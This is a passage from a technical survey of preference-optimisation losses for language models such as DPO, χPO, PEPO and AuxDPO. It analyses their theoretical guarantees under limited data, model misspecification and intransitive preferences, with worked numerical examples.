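where $\pi^*$ and $m$ now refer to the optimum of the new objective. Since $\pi^*$ is unknown, they put the reference model's probabilities in the bracket and substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The loss, which they call constrained preference optimisation (CPO), is DPO's with an offset:

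$$-\log\sigma\left(m - \gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

It is tractable, and developers can compute the offsets before training. If $\gamma$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the worst pair in the data, the optimal policy is guaranteed to rank every pair correctly.

The proof of this guarantee has the same gap as the equivalence theorem. If the reference probabilities in the example are 0.05 and 0.5, with $\beta=1$, the threshold is 0.042. At $\gamma=0.05$ the offset is 1.1, and by the theorem the odds in favour of the preferred answer should be 1.2. Minimising the loss over both kinds of judgement gives odds of 0.94, so the preferred answer is still less likely than the other, and $\gamma$ has to reach about 0.053 to correct this. If the data contain only judgements for the preferred answer, the guarantee is true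 but adds nothing to DPO, whose loss also keeps falling until that answer is the more likely one.

The formula is also hard to apply to long texts. For a 100-token answer with an average token probability of one half, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is about $10^{30}$. At the value Yang and colleagues use, $\gamma=0.25$, the offset would be far larger than the margin and give every pair the same weight. Rafailov and colleagues saw models degenerate under that condition. The experiments presumably used rescaled probabilities.

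A second version, E-CPOC, imposes a minimum log-odds $\gamma$ on each pair as a hard constraint. Its offset is a smooth version of $\beta\max(0,\gamma-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the reference model's log-odds. On a pair that the reference model gets badly wrong, subtracting this offset from the margin cancels $\delta$ and leaves $\beta$ times the difference between the policy's log-odds and $\gamma$. So E-CPOC works like DPO where the reference model is right and drops the reference model where it is wrong. Yang and colleagues have not tested it.

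They tested CPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it scored 32.6% against 28.9%, with 90% intervals of about two points either way. The gap was much wider when they made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from part of the data. With 20% of the data, CPO scored 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 17.2%. With 40%, the scores were 24.3% and 16.0%.

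These results suggest that a bad reference model harms DPO, as the formula for the KL target predicts. They don't show that fixing this requires a new objective. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 corrected the ranking in the example, and Yang and colleagues say that developers can deal with such violations in RLHF by adjusting $\beta$ or improving the reward model.

### The case for the KL target

The mirror policy discards information that is in the reference model but not in the preference pairs. Suppose a prompt has one good answer and a million nonsensical ones, and people prefer the good answer to each nonsensical one 999 times in 1,000. The mirror policy gives the good answer only about 0.1% of the time, because the small shares of a million bad answers add up. If the reference model gives the good answer 99% of the time, the KL target at $\beta=1$ gives it more than 99.99% of the time.

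Language has far more than a million nonsensical strings per prompt, so a true mirror policy over all possible texts would almost certainly produce gibberish. EXPO avoids this because $\beta$ stays above zero, training stops early and the compared answers come from sensible models, so it also depends on the reference model. The problem cannot appear in the tests with three answers, because someone might want any of the three.

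The second defence concerns what users want. When 80% of annotators choose the correct answer to a factual question and 20% choose a wrong one, the mirror policy gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time. A target that amplifies the majority removes this error, but it also suppresses the minority's preference when people disagree about a matter of taste, such as the tone of a poem. Hu and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which people like two answers almost equally and dislike a third. Maximising reward alone would always produce the slightly preferred answer. The KL target is less drastic. At $\beta=0.1$, with an even reference model, it turns a preference of 51% into a split of about 60 to 40. Hu and colleagues also grant that whether the strong interpolation criterion deserves priority may depend on the application.

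Researchers cannot choose between the targets by proving theorems, because each proof assumes one of them. They could choose by experiment, if they collected many judgements on each pair of answers and recorded why people disagreed. They would then train models with DPO and EXPO over a full range of $\beta$, and measure how often users prefer the answers and how closely the frequencies of different answers match the spread of opinion. They would need to score factual and stylistic prompts separately, and also prompts on which the reference model already matched that spread. If DPO with a well-chosen $\beta$ did as well as EXPO on this last group, the preservation theorem would matter little in practice. If DPO could improve on the other prompts only by getting worse on this group, developers who care about the spread of opinion would have good reason to change the target.

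## Whether the guarantees survive limited preference data

The recovery guarantees apply to a policy fitted to the true preference probabilities of pairs that together link every answer. A typical preference dataset has much less information, with one judgement per pair and a few answers per prompt. A developer cannot tell a strong preference from a weak one with too few judgements, and training on too few answers can raise the probability of texts that nobody has judged.

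### One judgement per pair

If a single annotator compares $a$ with $b$ and prefers $a$, the observed preference for $a$ is 1. DPO's loss on this pair, as on any unanimous pair, keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever $\beta$ is, and the best policy never produces $b$. Azar and colleagues designed IPO to prevent this.

Kim and colleagues' theorem for BPO assumes that every preference probability is above zero, as it is under the Bradley-Terry model. When each comparison has only one label, the observed frequencies don't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover this case.

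The squared loss, $(m-1)^2$, is minimised at a margin of 1. At $\beta=0.1$, this margin still multiplies the odds of $a$ against $b$ by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With IPO's scaling, which puts the minimum at ½, the factor is 148. If the true preference for $a$ were only 51%, the KL target would multiply the odds by 1.5. IPO's derivation relies on comparing each answer with many others so that the labels average out, which is impossible when a prompt has only two answers. The squared loss therefore prevents a complete collapse, but one label can still move the policy far in the wrong direction.

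Adding a few more annotators doesn't remove the problem. When the true preference is 80%, five annotators are unanimous 33% of the time and ten are unanimous 11% of the time.

### How quickly the margins grow

Every BPO loss falls without end on a unanimous pair, but the speed varies enormously. Kim and colleagues give the gradient of the Basu family with respect to the model ratio $R=e^{-m}$. Converting it to the margin, a step that their paper leaves out, gives the slope

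$$\ell'(m) = -(\lambda+1)\big(R^{\lambda+1}+R^{-\lambda}\big).$$

As the margin grows, $R$ goes to zero. For $\lambda$ between −1 and 0, both terms vanish, so the push on the pair fades. At $\lambda=0$, the slope approaches −1, so the push does not fade. For $\lambda$ above 0, the second term grows without limit, so the push keeps growing with the margin. For $\lambda\ge0$, the loss on a unanimous pair has no lower bound, whereas DPO's loss cannot fall below zero.

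Suppose the margin of one such pair could move freely during training, at a speed equal to the size of the slope. The table uses the scaled version of the losses (SBA), which all start at the same speed as DPO.

| Loss | Size of slope at large $m$ | Time for the margin to go from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $e^{-m}$ | 22,035 |
| SBA, λ = −½ | $\tfrac12 e^{-m/2}$ | 590 |
| SBA, λ = 0 | ¼ | 37 |
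| SBA, λ = 1.2 | $\tfrac14 e^{1.2m}$ | 2.8 |

In the last row, the margin becomes infinite in a finite time.

At $\lambda=-\tfrac12$, which Kim and colleagues use outside their dialogue experiments, the push fades. In the dialogue experiments, $\lambda=1.2$ did best, winning 57.0% of comparisons against the dataset's preferred answers, compared with 48.0% for $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ and 48.5% for DPO. They judged 100 prompts, so the standard error is about five points. At $\lambda=1.2$, only the clipping of $R$ stops the margin of a unanimous pair from growing past 4.6. With $\beta=0.1$, that allows the two answers' log-ratios to differ by 46, which changes the odds by a factor of about $10^{20}$.

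### Shared parameters and early stopping

In practice, nobody trains each margin separately until it diverges. A network computes all the margins from the same parameters, so similar pairs with opposite labels act somewhat like repeated judgements of one pair. If the network cannot distinguish these pairs, their shared margin settles at a finite value. Training is also short; Kim and colleagues make one pass through the data, so each pair contributes to a single update.

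Both protections weaken with longer training, because a large network can learn to tell individual pairs apart. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with DPO. Each model's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. DPO declined similarly in the SquaredPO experiments. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for this pattern, in which the loss keeps improving while the answers get worse.

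Barla and colleagues tried the natural remedy of stopping when the loss on held-out pairs is lowest, but this selected a checkpoint with a lower win rate than others from the same run. The validation loss measures how well the policy ranks existing answers, but users see the answers it generates. Early stopping can still work if developers sample answers at each checkpoint and have someone judge them, which brings back some of the work that DPO was supposed to save.

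These runs don't show why DPO deteriorates. Diverging margins would explain it, and so would a shift of probability towards answers outside the dataset.

### More judgements and the shape of the loss

Suppose $n$ people judge a pair and $k$ of them prefer $a$. The ratio test holds for every preference probability, including the observed frequency $k/n$. With a flexible policy, every BPO loss is therefore minimised at the log-odds of $k/n$, so choosing another loss in the family cannot reduce the sampling error.

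For a true preference $p$, the standard error of that margin is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. With 100 judgements, it is 0.2 for an even split and about 1 for a 99% preference. Dividing it by $\beta$ gives the error in the policy's log-odds. At $\beta=0.1$, the 0.2 error for an even split multiplies or divides the policy's odds by 7.4.

The squared loss has a much smaller error. Its best margin is $2k/n-1$, with a standard error of 0.1 for the even split and 0.02 for the 99% preference. The error is smaller because the loss estimates $2p-1$ instead of the log-odds, and near certainty $2p-1$ barely changes as the log-odds change. Converting the estimate back into log-odds would bring back the larger error.

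This calculation also explains a factor in theoretical bounds on preference learning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of $g$ gives $1/(p(1-p)) = e^g+2+e^{-g}$, so the number of judgements needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the gap. A gap of 5 requires about 38 times as many judgements as a gap of zero. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* calls this exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. Barla and colleagues say that losses with a finite minimum or better curvature sometimes help in practice, but none of them provably prevents over-optimisation.

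### Measuring coverage

Even exact preference probabilities would say nothing about answers outside the dataset, as the three-answer example showed. Researchers measure how well the data cover a policy $\pi$ with the coefficient

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the compared answers. A policy identical to $\pi_{\text{data}}$ has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives an answer with a probability of one half in the data has a coefficient of 2, and if the data produce that answer once in 10,000 samples, the coefficient is 10,000.

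The coefficient matters because it limits how far errors can spread. Let $e(y)$ be the error in an answer's estimated reward. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[|e(y)|\big] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[e(y)^2\big]}.$$

Training can make the error on the right small. Whether this is enough for the policy's own answers depends on $C^\pi$.

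Guarantees come in two strengths. Let $\bar\pi$ be any policy with which one wants to compare the trained one. Under a single-policy guarantee, the data needed to do nearly as well as $\bar\pi$ depend on $C^{\bar\pi}$. Under an all-policy guarantee, they depend on

$$C^{\text{all}} = \max_{\pi\in\Pi} C^{\pi},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the model can represent. If $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, $C^{\text{all}}$ is at least the number of possible answers, or about $10^{470}$ for texts of 100 tokens. DPO's known guarantees are of this kind, because a policy that the data cover badly may look excellent by mistake.

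*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already introduced a method that competes with any policy the data cover. Such methods typically fit a reward model and estimate its uncertainty, then maximise the reward minus the uncertainty. Barla and colleagues explain that these methods are rarely used because nobody has a practical way to compute the usual uncertainty estimates for large language models.

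### How χPO builds caution into the loss

Huang, Zhan and colleagues designed χPO to get a single-policy guarantee from a tractable loss. When the reference model generates the data, the coverage coefficient equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence from that model, so a penalty on the divergence is a direct penalty on poor coverage. The KL penalty penalises poor coverage much less. If a policy gives 10% of its probability to an answer that the reference model produces once in a million samples, and otherwise follows the reference model, the KL divergence is about 1.06, while the coverage coefficient is about 10,000.

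The method replaces the logarithm in DPO's loss with $\varphi(u)=u+\log u$, where $u$ is the ratio of policy to reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R_{\max}}\big[\beta\varphi(u_w)-\beta\varphi(u_l)\big]\Big).$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the clipping keeps the bracketed term between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$. Without clipping, χPO would have DPO's problem with single labels, because $\log u_l$ still goes to minus infinity as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee holds for any positive weight on the logarithm up to 1.

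The caution comes from the way that rewards turn into probabilities. At the optimum, $\varphi(u)$ equals the reward divided by $\beta$, plus a constant for the prompt. The ratios average 1 under the reference model, so some answer has $u\le1$ and therefore $\varphi(u)\le1$. No answer's $\varphi(u)$ can exceed that one's by more than $R_{\max}/\beta$, which gives

$$u \le 1+\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}.$$

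For the KL target, the ratio of an answer's probability to its probability under the reference model can reach $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this limit is about 22,000, compared with 11 for χPO. If the reference model gives an answer once in a million samples, χPO can raise that to at most 11 in a million, however much the fitted reward overrates the answer.

The main theorem compares the policy $\hat\pi$ that χPO learns from $n$ pairs with any $\bar\pi$. Let $J$ be the average true reward, $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails, and $V_{\max}$ a limit on the difference $|\beta\varphi(u_a)-\beta\varphi(u_b)|$ between any two answers. Then, up to a constant factor,

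$$J(\bar\pi)-J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\bar\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \beta\,C^{\bar\pi} + \frac{V_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

The second term accounts for too much caution and grows with $\beta$, while the third accounts for trusting the data too much and shrinks as $\beta$ grows. With the best $\beta$ for a given $\bar\pi$, the total is of the same order as the first term, so halving the shortfall takes four times as much data. Choosing that $\beta$ requires knowing $C^{\bar\pi}$. Otherwise, the bound grows with $C^{\bar\pi}$ instead of with its square root.

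Under this guarantee, a policy trained on enough data is nearly as good as any well-covered alternative, including the reference model, whose coefficient is 1. Unlike a recovery guarantee, this one does not ensure that training finds the usual target.

The bound shows how the error depends on coverage, but it is too large to guarantee a useful result for a real training run. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, counting every setting of the parameters as a policy makes $\log|\Pi|$ about $9\times10^{10}$. With 60,000 pairs, the square root in the bound is then over 1,000 before multiplying by the other factors, while rewards only range from 0 to $R_{\max}$.

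The guarantee also assumes that the limit $V_{\max}$ holds for all answers. The loss clips only compared pairs, and nothing in training checks whether other answers stay within the limit. Huang and colleagues note that every policy that violates the limit could be removed beforehand, but concede that this may be difficult in practice.

### An example with an overrated answer

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four answers. Half the time, the reference model gives a decent answer with a reward of ½. It gives each of two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, and a worthless answer the rest of the time. One rare answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner does not know which.

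With $n=10$, there is a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, in which case both guesses fit equally well. Suppose the learner guesses wrongly, and DPO and χPO both start from the same mistaken reward. The following table shows the resulting policies.

| Policy | Decent | Rare, good | Rare, bad | Worthless | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
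| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.06 | < 0.001 | 0.94 | < 0.001 | 0.03 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.002 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| DPO, β = 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| χPO, β = 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

At $\beta=0.1$, DPO does far worse than the reference model. Both answers in the data lose probability to an answer that nobody judged, so this is also a case of likelihood displacement. Under χPO, the decent answer becomes more likely.

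The last two rows use values of $\beta$ close to the best for each method, and the gap nearly closes. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall against the decent answer stays large for any $\beta$ up to $1/(2\log n)$, however big $n$ gets. But at twice that limit, $\beta=1/\log n$, the shortfall in this example shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and is about 0.01 at $n=10{,}000$, where χPO's can be below 0.001. The four-answer example therefore shows that χPO is less sensitive to $\beta$ and improves faster with data, but it doesn't show that DPO must fail. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show a failure at every $\beta$.

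A simpler remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term, computed on the reference model's answers, to DPO's loss, but it fails on the same construction. Earlier work proved a single-policy guarantee for this combined loss, but only if mixing any two policies in $\Pi$ yields another policy in $\Pi$. Fixed-size networks do not have this property, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee fails without it.

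In tests by other groups, χPO did at most slightly better than DPO. The two scored about the same on general benchmarks in the SquaredPO experiments. In the dialogue experiments of Kim and colleagues, χPO won 53.5% of comparisons with the preferred answers and DPO won 48.5%, but the difference is within the sampling error. χPO's answers were also less varied than DPO's.

### An ensemble that does not need the data distribution

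χPO's guarantee has a condition that public datasets often break. The ratio $u$ measures coverage only if the reference model generated the compared answers. The answers in UltraFeedback, for example, come from a range of models, including GPT-4. A good answer from GPT-4 may be very unlikely under a small reference model, and χPO then treats it as poorly covered even though annotators have judged it. Developers cannot correct this by using GPT-4's probabilities instead, since they don't have access to them.

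Barla and colleagues therefore estimate uncertainty from disagreement between models. Their method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO), splits the preference data into $L$ equal parts and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(m+s)$. The shift $s\ge0$ means that a smaller margin $m$ is enough for a given preference, and it is larger where data are scarce. The value of $s$ made little difference in the experiments.

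PEPO then combines the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_L$ by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives to an answer:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x) \propto \min_{i}\ \pi_i(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_i(x)}.$$

The correction $\zeta_i(x)$ puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale. Suppose we ignore it, and two policies give three answers probabilities of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.05, 0.35). Taking the lower probability for each answer gives (0.60, 0.05, 0.10), which sums to 0.75, and dividing by that sum gives a combined policy of (0.80, 0.07, 0.13). The answer on which the policies agree gains probability, while an answer that only one policy rates highly ends up with less than that policy gave it. An answer that one policy overrates by accident is unlikely to be overrated by another trained on different data.

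The theorem covers a finite table of prompts $X$ and answers $A$. Let $J_\beta$ be the KL-regularised objective under the true reward. With $N$ pairs, and leaving out logarithmic factors and powers of $R_{\max}$,

$$J_\beta(\bar\pi)-J_\beta(\pi_{\text{out}}) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{C^{\bar\pi}\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|X|\,|A|^2}{N}}.$$

This is a single-policy guarantee that requires no knowledge of $\pi_{\text{data}}$ or of $C^{\bar\pi}$. It also comes close to a recovery guarantee for finite data. If $\bar\pi$ is the usual target $\pi^*$, the left side equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{out}}\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so the output policy approaches $\pi^*$ as $N$ grows, provided the data cover $\pi^*$.

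For text, the theorem is even further from practice than χPO's. The number of answers enters as a square, and the required ensemble size is

$$L=\left\lceil\tfrac72\log\big(|X|\,|A|^2/\delta\big)\right\rceil.$$

With $10^{470}$ possible answers, that is more than 7,500 policies, but Barla and colleagues found that two or three were enough in their experiments. Adding more policies eventually hurt the 7-billion-parameter models, because each policy had less data. They think the most important open problem is still extending the guarantee to general classes of policies without knowing the data distribution.

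Training takes little more compute than ordinary DPO, since each policy is a small set of added weights trained only on its share of the data. Most of the extra compute goes to generation. To sample from the combined policy exactly, a program draws an answer from one member, computes its probability under all the others, and accepts or rejects it. The less the members' distributions overlap, the more attempts this takes. If two members overlap by 99% on each token, their overlap on a 500-token answer can be as low as 0.7%, in which case each answer takes about 150 attempts.

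For their larger experiments, Barla and colleagues use a faster approximation that combines the ensemble members token by token. The theorem does not cover this approximation. Neither version produces a single set of weights, so PEPO suits the last stage of training but not an intermediate one.

The PEPO experiments used UltraFeedback for training and AlpacaEval 2 to compare each trained model with its starting model, taking the best epoch for each method. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, token-level PEPO had a win rate of 76.1%, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with supervised fine-tuning. With Mistral-7B, the win rates were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of caution, because PEPO uses several policies for every token and the other methods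 use one. The win rates over the course of training are better evidence of that benefit. With enough policies in the ensemble, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, while DPO's fell.

### What only more data can supply

Neither χPO nor PEPO can find the good rare answer in the four-answer example. If it never appears in the data, nothing distinguishes it from the bad one, and a careful method can do no better than the decent answer. Developers need about 1.5 million comparisons for that prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the reference model gives once in a million samples, and seeing it once would still not establish how good it is.

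A fuller penalty has the same limitation. In the three-answer example, where annotators compared only $a$ and $b$, the perfect fit closest to the reference model in KL divergence is about (0.61, 0.15, 0.23). Proximalized Preference Optimization, which restores a fuller penalty, removes the ambiguity by keeping the policy near the reference model in this way. That is a sensible default, but it is wrong if people would in fact prefer $c$ 96% of the time. Likewise, a loss that stops at a finite margin reacts less strongly to a single vote, but one vote is not enough to determine whether the underlying preference is 51% or 99%.

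Developers can collect the missing comparisons more efficiently by sampling new answers from the policy during training and having people or another model judge them. If the policy has mistakenly begun to favour an answer, that answer soon appears among the samples, and the new labels correct the error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such online methods reduce over-optimisation, but they consider the extra feedback too costly or impractical in many settings.

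## Whether the guarantees survive limited models and inconsistent preferences

The recovery guarantees for DPO and BPO assume that the network can represent the target policy and that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Either assumption can fail, which statisticians call misspecification, and collecting more comparisons does not fix it. If preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, no reward describes them.

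### DPO as a projection

For a pair with true preference probability $p$, DPO's average loss is a constant plus $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\sigma(m))$, the divergence between the true preference and the one that the policy implies. If the data contain $n_{ab}$ comparisons of each pair $(a,b)$, training therefore minimises

$$\sum_{(a,b)} n_{ab}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ab}\,\|\,\sigma(m_{ab})\big)$$

over the policies that the network can represent. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* describes this geometrically. The true reward is a point in a very large space, and the rewards $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ that the network can express form a surface in it. DPO returns the point on the surface that is closest to the true reward, where the counts $n_{ab}$ determine how much each pair contributes to the distance.

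If the true reward lies on the surface of rewards the network can represent, every term in the sum can be zero at once, and it doesn't matter how many times each pair was compared. Otherwise, fitting one pair better means fitting another worse, and the compromise depends on those counts. The surface has at most as many dimensions as the network has parameters, typically billions, while a reward on 100-token answers needs about $10^{470}$ numbers. The true reward is therefore almost certainly off the surface, but we can't infer how far off from the number of dimensions.

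### A failure with exact preferences

The paper's example has three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each the same probability. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ makes $a$ more likely relative to $c$, and $b$ less likely relative to $c$ by the same factor. Since $a$ and $b$ are both better than $c$, no value of $\theta$ fits all the preferences. The comparisons of $a$ with $c$ push $\theta$ up, and all the others push it down.

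The following table uses exact Bradley-Terry probabilities and $\beta=1$. The last row shows the policy in this family that maximises reward minus the KL penalty.

| Policy | Comparisons a–b, b–c, a–c | Probabilities of a, b, c | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
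| Best in the family | any | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.42 |

With the lopsided counts, DPO makes the best answer the least likely and performs worse than the reference model. The reversal begins once comparisons of $a$ with $c$ are about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO trained on the same data gives the second-best answer 98% of the time.

Lack of data can't explain this failure, because the probabilities are exact and the data include every pair. Kim and colleagues' SBA loss with $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ has the same recovery guarantee as DPO but doesn't help much, giving $\theta=0.39$ compared with DPO's $0.40$. IPO also lowers the average reward, to 0.97.

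With an accurate reward model, the best policy under RLHF can't have a lower reward than the reference model. The reference model belongs to the family and its KL penalty is zero, so the best policy's reward minus its penalty is at least the reference model's reward. The penalty is never negative, so the best policy's reward is also at least that high.

### The remedy with auxiliary variables

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, gives each answer an extra adjustable number $\delta(y)$ and trains with the loss $-\log\sigma(m+\delta_w-\delta_l)$. If these numbers were free, they could fit every preference while the policy stayed where it was. AuxDPO therefore allows only adjustments that satisfy, on average over prompts,

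$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) = 0,$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Adding such a $\delta$ to the reward leaves the first step of policy optimisation unchanged. The adjustments can thus absorb the part of the reward that the network cannot act on.

In the example, the constraint requires $\delta(a)=\delta(b)$. This shared adjustment accounts for how much better both answers are than $c$, so $\theta$ only has to fit the comparison between $a$ and $b$. The fit is exact at $\theta=-0.5$, regardless of the counts, and raises the average reward to 1.20.

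AuxDPO's minimiser provably approaches the best available policy when $\beta$ is large, because a large penalty keeps the policy close enough to the reference model for a linear approximation to hold. In this example, the best $\theta$ at $\beta=10$ is −0.053 and AuxDPO gives −0.050. At $\beta=1$, the best $\theta$ is about −1.0, and AuxDPO moves only half as far as it should. At $\beta=0.1$ the error is harmless here, since AuxDPO gives the best answer 99% of the time, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this in general.

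AuxDPO needs no reward model or new samples, but it needs the reference model's gradient for every answer, so it is not tractable in the strict sense. When used to train a model with 8 billion parameters on eight GPUs, AuxDPO reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

The method also changes when applied to a large network. A dataset of $n$ pairs has $2n$ adjustments, and the constraint requires a weighted sum of $2n$ gradient vectors to be zero. When the network has far more parameters than the dataset has answers, these vectors will normally be linearly independent, so the only solution is $\delta=0$. But their independence also means that small parameter changes can produce any combination of margins on the training pairs, so near the reference model there is no misspecification on those pairs to correct. The implementation for large models, which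 the theorem doesn't cover, replaces the constraint with a penalty computed within each batch and adds a term that rewards nonzero adjustments.

AuxDPO nevertheless did well in experiments. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, Llama-3.1-8B started at 25.4%. Training on UltraFeedback raised it to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. With training pairs from MMLU-Pro instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

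A further experiment varied the number of trainable parameters. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when only the last layer or a small adapter was trained, as expected if it corrects misspecification. But its 12-point lead on MMLU-Pro came from training all the parameters, where misspecification should matter least. Since the experiments also lack a comparison with two-stage RLHF, they don't establish that AuxDPO improves results by moving the policy towards RLHF's solution.

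### Ranking errors in a restricted class

One could give up on recovering the target and ask only that the policy rank pairs correctly, which means giving the margin the right sign. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that even this fails for ordinary neural networks. They call a loss consistent for a class of models if a model whose loss is close to the lowest in the class must also have a ranking error close to the lowest in the class. (Their definition includes correction terms, which are zero in the example below.)

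The negative result relies on three assumptions about the class of models. First, the class contains a model that gives every answer the same score. Second, for any pair of answers, it contains a model that ranks the pair correctly. Third, for some pairs, such as near-synonyms, no model in the class can separate the scores by more than a tiny amount.

Suppose that all the data concern one such pair, that everyone prefers the same answer, and that the largest possible margin is 0.01. The best model in the class ranks the pair correctly and has a logistic loss of 0.688. A model that gives both answers equal scores has a loss of 0.693, and it ranks the pair wrongly under the convention that ties count as errors. The two losses differ by only 0.005, but the ranking errors are 0 and 1. The difference in loss shrinks with the largest possible margin, so no useful bound on the ranking error can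 hold for every distribution of data. The argument also applies to an explicit reward model, because it concerns only scores.

Mohri and Zhong overstate their result when they say that minimising the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. A misranked pair has a logistic loss of at least 0.693, so if the average loss is 0.01, the model misranks at most 1.4% of pairs. In their construction, the loss only gets near the lowest value that a weak class of models can reach, which is not near zero. The exact minimiser also ranks the pair correctly.

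Consistency returns if every model in the class separates every pair by a margin of at least $\gamma$. With DPO's loss, the excess ranking error is then at most the excess loss divided by $\gamma$. But a continuous model can't satisfy this condition if its preference between two answers changes from one prompt to another, because the margin must pass through zero somewhere between those prompts.

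Training therefore uses the loss $\ell(m-\gamma)$, which builds in the requirement by raising the target margin by $\gamma$. The resulting bound divides the excess loss by $\ell(-\gamma)$ and adds an approximation gap, which arises because the model class cannot reach the target margin. On the near-synonymous pair with $\gamma=1$, this gap is 0.994, so the bound allows a ranking error of almost 1 in the case that motivated the shift.

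For the logistic loss, a larger $\gamma$ can also make the gap worse. If a model can rank every pair correctly but cannot produce a margin above 2, and people are unanimous, the gap is at least 0.18 with no shift, 0.24 with $\gamma=1$ and 0.53 with $\gamma=4$. A cubic hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)^3$, reduces the figure for $\gamma=4$ to 0.22, and Mohri and Zhong recommend losses with such steep tails when capacity is limited. But that loss fails the ratio test, because without a shift its best margin for an 80% preference is 0.33, while the log-odds are 1.39.

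Ordinary DPO has been proved to rank correctly in one setting. The data must contain finitely many pairs with unanimous, non-contradictory labels, and the network must be able to rank them all correctly and to scale up its scores without limit. If the loss then tends to zero, so does the ranking error. However, DPO has no finite minimiser under these conditions, so the recovery guarantee does not hold.

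Their practical method, SA-DPO, makes the shift proportional to the difference in meaning between two answers. For near-synonyms the shift vanishes and the loss becomes DPO's, so the method cannot remove the failure they proved for such pairs. In a test with 100 near-identical pairs, DPO stopped at a margin of about 1.7 and SA-DPO reached about 6.3. But shifting the loss never lowers it, so SA-DPO's policy would also have scored far better on DPO's loss, which means DPO's run had not reached its minimum. On UltraFeedback, SA-DPO raised Llama-3-8B's ranking accuracy from 59% to 70% on the most ambiguous fifth of the test pairs, and from 77% to 79% on clearly different answers. In a test with another model, an automatic judge preferred SA-DPO's answers to DPO's 58.5% of the time. These gains may be real, but the consistency theorem doesn't explain them.

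### Preferences that no reward can express

A larger network helps only if there is a reward to represent. Margins are differences between scores, so for any three answers

$$m(a,b)+m(b,c)+m(c,a)=0.$$

Wills and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the log-odds of people's preferences sum to zero around every triangle, some reward reproduces those preferences exactly. They call this sum the triangle's curl. When the curl isn't zero, no policy fits all three preferences, however flexible.

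Suppose that people prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, each 70% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of 0.847, so the curl is 2.54. The average logistic loss on one pair is

$$0.7\log(1+e^{-m})+0.3\log(1+e^{m}) = \log(1+e^{-m})+0.3\,m.$$

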